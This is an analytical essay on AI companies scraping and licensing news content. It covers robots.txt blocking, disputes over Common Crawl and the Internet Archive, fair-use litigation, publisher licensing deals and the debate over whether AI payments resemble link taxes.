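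AI companies can also get pages from outside suppliers. Researchers at the security firm Human set up decoy sites and tried to make AI tools scrape them. The tools' own crawlers never visited the sites, but the tools still got the content. The researchers found signs of commercial scraping services in the logs and think AI companies are outsourcing the work, though they called the results preliminary. Human, like DataDome and Tollbit, sells a remedy for the problem it measures, but the evidence from Knight and Wired points to the same conclusion.

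Robots.txt does the most damage to honest crawlers, because only they obey it. Two of the best known of these belong to non-profits, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

### Common Crawl and paywalled articles

In his September article, Masnick presented Common Crawl as a casualty of blocking. Its crawler identifies itself and tries not to overload sites, yet large parts of the web now block it, which is a loss for research. But AI companies also train models on its archives, so a publisher that acts on Masnick's concession about training has a good reason to block it.

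Masnick adds that a site missing from training data may become invisible in AI answers. His evidence is an anecdote from a search consultant whose company blocked Common Crawl and then found that an AI platform recommended obscure competitors instead. A company selling goods benefits when a chatbot names it, but a newspaper usually needs the reader to visit its site. If Masnick is right that one site's articles add little to a model and that absence from the model is ruinous, then a single publisher has almost no bargaining power, which publishers have complained about since the first link taxes.

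On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who found millions of articles from paywalled publications in Common Crawl's archives, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Publishers had asked Common Crawl to remove their work, and it had told some of them that the removal was 50%, 70% or 80% done. But Reisner found that none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016. The search tool on Common Crawl's website also showed no captures for publishers whose articles were still in the files.

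Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying lying to publishers or going behind paywalls. He said that the crawler honours robots.txt and never logs in to a site, and that nobody can edit the archive files without breaking them. Common Crawl therefore responds to removal requests by leaving the pages out of later crawls and hiding copies already archived from its public tools.

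The two sides may be making different claims about paywalls, since a crawler can stay logged out and still collect articles that readers normally pay for. Skrenta's explanation largely confirms Reisner's finding on removal. If nobody can edit the files, it is unclear what Common Crawl's lawyer meant in December 2024 by telling a Danish publishers' group that about half its members' content "has been removed". Publishers became more suspicious because Common Crawl had taken money from the AI industry. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023, which Skrenta says bought no influence.

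The archive is still as valuable to researchers, but a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of future training datasets has to block the crawler beforehand, because it can't rely on asking for their removal later.

### The Internet Archive

The Internet Archive has saved copies of web pages since 1996, and anyone can view them through its Wayback Machine. Reddit announced in 2025 that it would block the Archive, because it wanted to sell its users' posts to AI companies and feared those companies could get the posts free from the Wayback Machine. News publishers followed, and in early 2026 Masnick returned to the subject in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*.

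The New York Times blocked the Archive's crawlers outright. The Guardian worked with the Archive on narrower limits, which hide its articles but leave its homepages and topic pages visible. In January Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, checked a list of 1,167 news sites and found 241 that used robots.txt to disallow at least one of the Archive's crawlers. It attributed 87% of those, or about 210 sites, to USA Today Co., the country's largest newspaper chain. The company had roughly that many sites on the list, so most of the 241 reflect one company's decision.

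By May the blocking had spread. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, counted 382 sites, 342 of them local, and found that five of the seven largest American local news publishers owned many of them. Deck and Tameez had checked more sites and crawler names than in January, so some of the increase did not come from new blocking.

Publishers have a plausible reason to restrict the Internet Archive's access to their pages. Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quotes Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of licensing, who said AI companies look for orderly databases and that the Archive's data interface would have been "an obvious place" to plug in their machines. He thought the Wayback Machine itself was less risky. Masnick calls the threat hypothetical. The Guardian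 admitted that it had documented no case of an AI company scraping its pages through the Wayback Machine, and by May no publisher had confirmed one to Nieman Lab.

Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, goes further in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*, where he calls the fears "understandable, but unfounded". He says the Archive limits how fast visitors can download pages and watches for scraping. "Unfounded" is too strong. A reader replied that material from the Archive had already appeared in AI datasets, and quoted Nieman Lab's finding that in January the Archive's own robots.txt still allowed every crawler. Waugh also cites an investigation that found AI bots taking publishers' stories from sources including internet archives. The risk is real, but nobody has shown how large it is or that blocking the Archive reduces it much.

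The harm from blocking the Archive is easier to see. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter covering parts of New York State with little local news, says he depends on archived stories from papers that have since closed. Karl Bode wrote on Techdirt in June that website owners had deleted the vast majority of his work from several decades in journalism. He sympathises with small outlets that fear AI companies will repackage their reporting, but has much less sympathy for the hedge funds and chains that own many of the sites now blocking the Archive.

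Masnick worries that historians will find conspiracy sites in the Archive but not The New York Times. The Times will presumably keep its own copies. But according to the Open Access Tracking Project's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026), Graham says a Times researcher told him the Wayback Machine had material the paper couldn't find in its own archives. The danger is greater for local papers, whose websites can vanish when an owner closes them. The Archive is helping to train 300 newsrooms by the end of 2027 in preserving their work. But a publisher's own archive can't do everything an independent one can, such as showing when the publisher has quietly changed a story.

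In Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), J. Emory Parker, an editor at the health news site Stat, said of the blocks, "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational." Each publisher gives up little by blocking the Archive and may protect something it can sell, but the blocks hurt everyone who needs the record later.

Masnick admits that he has no "clean answer". A commenter under his article, who runs websites and spends much of his time fighting AI crawlers, offered a partial one. Publishers could give the Archive a private feed of their articles, which it would store now and open to researchers later. AI companies couldn't scrape the Archive's copies while they were private, but the feed wouldn't help reporters who use the Archive to check whether last week's story has changed.

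## Paying to train AI on journalism

Pay-per-crawl charges for fetching a page. Many publishers also want AI companies to pay for what they do with the page, and they rely mainly on copyright to press that demand. Their success in the United States depends on fair use, the rule that permits some uses of a work without permission or payment.

In Techdirt's *If Creators Suing AI Companies Over Copyright Win*, published in December 2023, Masnick predicted that if copyright owners won, AI companies would have to buy licences from one or two giant collection societies, which gather copyright fees and share them out. He expected that much of the money would go on administration, creators would get a few pennies each, and only the biggest technology companies could afford the total.

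Glyn Moody made a similar case in his May 2025 Techdirt article *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”*. He was responding to Make it Fair, a campaign in which British newspapers ran similar front covers to demand payment for AI training.

Masnick doesn't object to technology companies voluntarily paying for journalism. In 2024 he wrote on Techdirt that their desire for high-quality training data was a good reason for them to fund journalism. But if companies can train on journalism for free, each benefits from good reporting no matter who funds it, so each has a reason to let its rivals pay.

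### Is training lawful?

Moody writes that AI companies analyse articles rather than steal them. Techdirt's *Stop Rushing To Copyright As A Tool To ‘Solve’ The Problems* compares training to reading a book and learning from it, and cites lawsuits over search engines and book scanning in which courts accepted copying as fair use. The precedents are a better argument than the comparison because copyright law regulates copying. A company has to copy an article to train on it, while a person can read it without making a copy.

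American courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each ruling rested on the facts of its own case. One of the judges said such copying will often be illegal, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Anthropic also paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated copies.

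In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on the editorial notes of a rival, Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case.

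The ruling still encouraged copyright owners, as the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, shows. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. For news, the ruling probably matters more to AI answers than to training. A chatbot that explains this morning's council meeting competes with the paper that covered it, but a model doesn't become a newspaper's competitor just by learning English partly from old articles.

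The most important case for publishers, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others. In September both sides asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case* that OpenAI says it found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' work in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000. That rate suggests that hardly anyone uses ChatGPT to get free copies of articles, although most chats have nothing to do with news, and a good paraphrase can replace an article as well as a copy can.

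Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, has proposed a compromise to the same judge. It accepts that training is fair use but says a chatbot that fetches pages to answer questions must obey their licences, according to Rijo (2026) in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. If Stein agrees, Masnick and Moody would be right about training, but publishers could still charge for the use that takes readers away from them.

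### How much is an article worth?

Masnick expects the fees to be small because an AI company needs to collect its training data only once. Moody adds that nobody can tell which works influenced a given answer. Payments would therefore have to be based on each work's share of the training data, which is tiny.

Press Gazette, a British trade publication that tracks publishers' AI deals, reports that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million over five years. Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Smaller deals are worth a few million dollars a year. OpenAI, for example, may be paying the publisher of the Times of India about $5 million a year. AI companies had committed about $3 billion to news publishers by around September 2025, according to *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* by Public Knowledge, an American group that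 campaigns for an open internet.

These deals do not refute Masnick, because most of the money is not clearly for training. Meta's tools can retrieve News Corp's new stories and use its archive, and Microsoft's deal with the Australian publisher Nine is for live answers. AI companies may also be paying to avoid lawsuits. For instance, the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its case against OpenAI when the two signed an agreement.

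Moody's measurement problem also matters much less for live answers, because a chatbot can record which articles it retrieved. ProRata, which builds AI search tools for publishers' sites, calculates how much of each answer came from each publisher and shares half of the advertising revenue among them.

Even some people who want AI companies to pay agree with Masnick about training. Kennedy's *A copyright expert’s big idea* quotes Paul Gerbino, who runs a licensing company, calling training "a singular, non-recurring event" that cannot sustain publishing. Gerbino wants publishers to charge for continuing access instead.

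### Who would get the money?

Masnick and Moody both think intermediaries and large copyright owners would keep most of the money AI companies paid to train on journalism. Moody points out that few EU countries have implemented the rule giving journalists a share of the payments created by the 2019 copyright directive.

So far the biggest publishers have the biggest deals. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes local newspapers, indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English as "effectively absent" from the market. That was too strong by October 2026, when Google said that more than 400 publications, including the Texas Tribune and Oil City News, had joined its AI pilot. Google pays them for material used in features such as audio briefings. Village Media, whose head had said he would rather have Facebook's traffic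 than Google's money, signed with OpenAI in September. It gets funding, software credits and technical help to build a guide to local services, and ChatGPT will cite its articles.

Masnick predicted that a giant collection society would emerge if courts or Congress made licences compulsory. They have not done so, and no such society has emerged. Brookings instead counts more than a dozen intermediaries, including Cloudflare and Microsoft.

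Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched in September 2025, comes closest to what he had in mind. Its standard lets a website state its terms in a form that crawlers can read. Unlike robots.txt, it lets a site allow some uses and charge for others. RSL also includes a non-profit, the RSL Collective, which plans to offer collective licensing by selling AI companies access to all its members' work for a single price.

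The Collective has about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian and the Associated Press, according to Oxford's Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. When the institute reported on the Collective's licensing plan in 2026, members were still reviewing it and the licence was not yet active. It is unclear which AI companies, if any, honour the standard. A crawler can ignore it as easily as robots.txt, so publishers still need technical blocks or a court to enforce it.

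Denmark shows that a collective can include small publishers and still fail to get them paid. One body represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with several search engines over snippets but none with OpenAI, which it sued in February 2026. Because Danish publishers negotiate together, none of them has its own deal with OpenAI either.

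### Who could afford to pay?

Masnick's last premise is that paying every creator pennies would add up to a bill that only companies like Google, Meta and OpenAI could pay, so small companies and open-source developers would drop out. Carrier and Slater (2025) reach a similar conclusion from antitrust policy in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, arguing that weakening copyright's limits would strengthen big technology companies. The law professor Sag argues in *A handful of cherries does not make a sundae* that licensing could not supply enough text for a leading model.

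Copyhype, a blog that defends copyright, replies that AI companies, with some exceptions, did not seek licences or try collective licensing before they scraped the web and declared everything fair use. That is a fair complaint about their conduct, but it doesn't show that licensing everything would have worked.

Cost is a poor excuse for the richest companies not to pay for journalism. Public Knowledge reports that publishers hope for a licensing market of up to $30 billion within a decade, which is less than half of one per cent of the estimated $7 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure. A start-up that can't afford the licences probably can't afford the data centres needed to compete at the frontier either.

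But Masnick's concern is more persuasive for universities and for people who adapt open models on modest hardware. A large flat fee could stop them, while a fee based on use or revenue would cost them little. The British publisher Reach has a usage-based deal with Amazon, and its chief executive thinks other companies could copy it. A law could also exempt research, as the EU's does. Public Knowledge says many public-interest projects there struggle to tell whether the exemption covers them, so a new exemption would need clear wording to help much.

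### Charging £500 an article

In June 2026 some British publishers tried using a contract instead of copyright. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping*, reports that 31 websites had adopted a "search-only contract" written by the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group. A site links to the contract from its terms of use or robots.txt. The contract lets search engines index the site but forbids AI companies to copy and reuse its articles, typically with a charge of £500 per article if they do.

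A publisher that suspects a breach questions the chatbot until its answers show it has used an article. The publisher then invoices the AI company and, if the company does not pay, brings a claim in a county court for about £50. The trade body PPA says this would stop AI companies from delaying compensation with years of appeals.

The price is implausible as a market rate, since copying Techdirt's 80,000 articles would cost £40 million. English courts can refuse to enforce a charge for breaking a contract if the charge is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. A publisher would first have to persuade the court that a company accepts a contract when its crawler fetches a page. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on such a claim. Trusted Reviews, one of the sites that adopted the contract, was still getting about 200,000 scrapes a day.

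### The case for a law

Publishers who want the state to step in argue that AI companies broke a bargain. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of RSL, says search engines took a little of publishers' work and sent readers back, while chatbots take the work and keep the readers. Leeds calls the old arrangement an "implied contract", but a court might not enforce it. A judge dismissed an antitrust suit over Google's AI summaries brought by Penske, which publishes entertainment news, after finding no agreement to sell Penske traffic (Rijo, 2026, *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit*).

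Brookings adds that lost clicks are too narrow a measure of what publishers contribute. Their articles also help teach models language and facts, and models need that earlier training to answer questions from today's news. Brookings therefore rejects paying publishers for live answers while treating training as free. This is a good argument for valuing training data as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one publisher's share is large.

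Brookings also argues that publishers are becoming more dependent on Google and Microsoft, because AI answers reduce their traffic and push them toward licensing, which the two companies increasingly control too. It recommends a statutory licence, under which a regulator would set the rates and publishers could opt out to make their own deals. It cites Australia and Canada as proof that governments can pass bargaining laws, but Meta's decision to drop news in Canada shows that such a law does not guarantee payment.

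Public Knowledge is more useful for answering Masnick because it agrees with him that training is usually fair use. It suggests extended collective licensing if voluntary deals stall. A collecting body would negotiate for every publisher of a certain kind, including non-members, unless they opted out. Small papers would get a share without hiring lawyers, and AI companies that paid would be protected from lawsuits. The state would supervise the system but leave the price to negotiation. This would help with Masnick's worry about small creators, but it would also create the kind of central collector he distrusts.

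The bills in Congress that Public Knowledge described in 2025 mostly dealt with consent and disclosure and did not set a fee. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, for example, would require AI companies to get permission before using copyrighted work. In February 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, released a more direct proposal, the draft AI Accountability for Publishers Act. According to Axios' *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping* (2026), the draft relies on unjust enrichment, the legal principle that someone who profits unfairly at another's expense should pay them back.

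As a first step, Britain's competition regulator required Google in June 2026 to let publishers opt out of its AI services, and barred it from punishing them in search results for doing so. The rules don't cover payment, but they make it safer for publishers to block Google's AI.

### Are these link taxes?

On Techdirt, Moody calls compulsory payment for training an "AI tax" and predicts that, like Europe's "snippet or link tax", it would raise too little to matter. Masnick's 2023 article does not compare such payments to link taxes. Outside Techdirt, Sag writes that a collective licensing body for AI would operate "more like a tax" and pay almost nobody except large copyright owners that already have deals.

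| | Link tax | Pay-per-crawl | Voluntary training licence | AI payment required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the payment is for | Links or snippets | Each page request | Training, often bundled with live answers | Training, live answers or both |
| Who compels it | The state | Nobody | Nobody, but lawsuits add pressure | The state |
| Can the payer decline? | Often, by dropping news | Yes, by going without the page | Yes, at the risk of a lawsuit | Only by doing without the work, if the law allows it |
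| Who sets the price | Negotiators or arbitrators | The publisher | Both sides | A regulator or negotiators |
| Does the paid-for use send readers back? | Yes | Sometimes | Training doesn't; live answers send a few | Training doesn't; live answers send a few |

Neither a voluntary licence nor pay-per-crawl is a link tax. A payment required by law is more like one, since the state would decide who qualifies and large owners would lobby over the formula. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a US federal bill, could be both a link tax and a way to make AI companies pay for training. It would let publishers bargain collectively with platforms over links and snippets. Its wording has not changed, but Public Knowledge says its supporters now describe it as also covering AI training.

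Moody's claim about the money is doubtful even for Europe. If the money from Google's first French agreement was divided evenly, each of the 121 publications received about $209,000 a year, which could pay for several reporters at a small paper.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Masnick's main warning about link taxes, that publishers will lose links, hardly applies to AI training. If a charge reduced training, publishers would lose little or nothing, because training sends them no readers. The charge would instead hurt people who use AI, whose models might learn less from careful reporting and more from sites that give their pages away. That is a reasonable objection to a compulsory charge, but it is different from the warning about lost links.

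### When readers don't click

AI answers are a harder problem for Techdirt than AI training, because they can replace the links the site has spent years defending. A 2026 article on Techdirt calls Google's new AI search "the publishing industry's worst nightmare". The new design moves ordinary results into a small side panel and encourages people to ask the chatbot more questions. The article predicts that publishers will lose still more traffic, and warns that Google "risks killing the very thing that sustains it".

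The available data support much of this. *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by Microsoft's own figures, its Copilot assistant cut click-through to publishers by 94% in the worst case. In a Reuters Institute survey, only a third of users said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Brookings reports that click-through rates from AI systems fell about six-fold, and that by the end of 2025 publishers with licensing deals had lost almost all of their early click-through advantage over those without.

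A recent German case also makes it harder to treat an AI answer as a link. A Munich court held Google responsible for false statements about two publishers in its AI summaries, because the summaries were Google's own content and not a list of results. Techdirt called the judgment "ground-breaking". The case was about false claims rather than copyright, and Google says it will appeal. But if an AI summary of the news is Google's own content, Masnick's defence of free linking does not automatically cover it.

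If a charge on AI answers made Google show fewer AI summaries and more ordinary links, publishers might gain readers. The evidence from Spain and Canada, where publishers lost readers along with links, is therefore of little use in predicting the effects of such a charge.

Refusing to let AI companies use its stories could also backfire on a publisher acting alone. When CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026 for copying its stories, a Perplexity spokesperson replied, "You can't copyright facts." If a chatbot cannot use one paper's report of an election result, it can get the result from another, and the first paper gets neither a fee nor a link. Refusing is a much stronger threat for a paper with stories that nobody else has.
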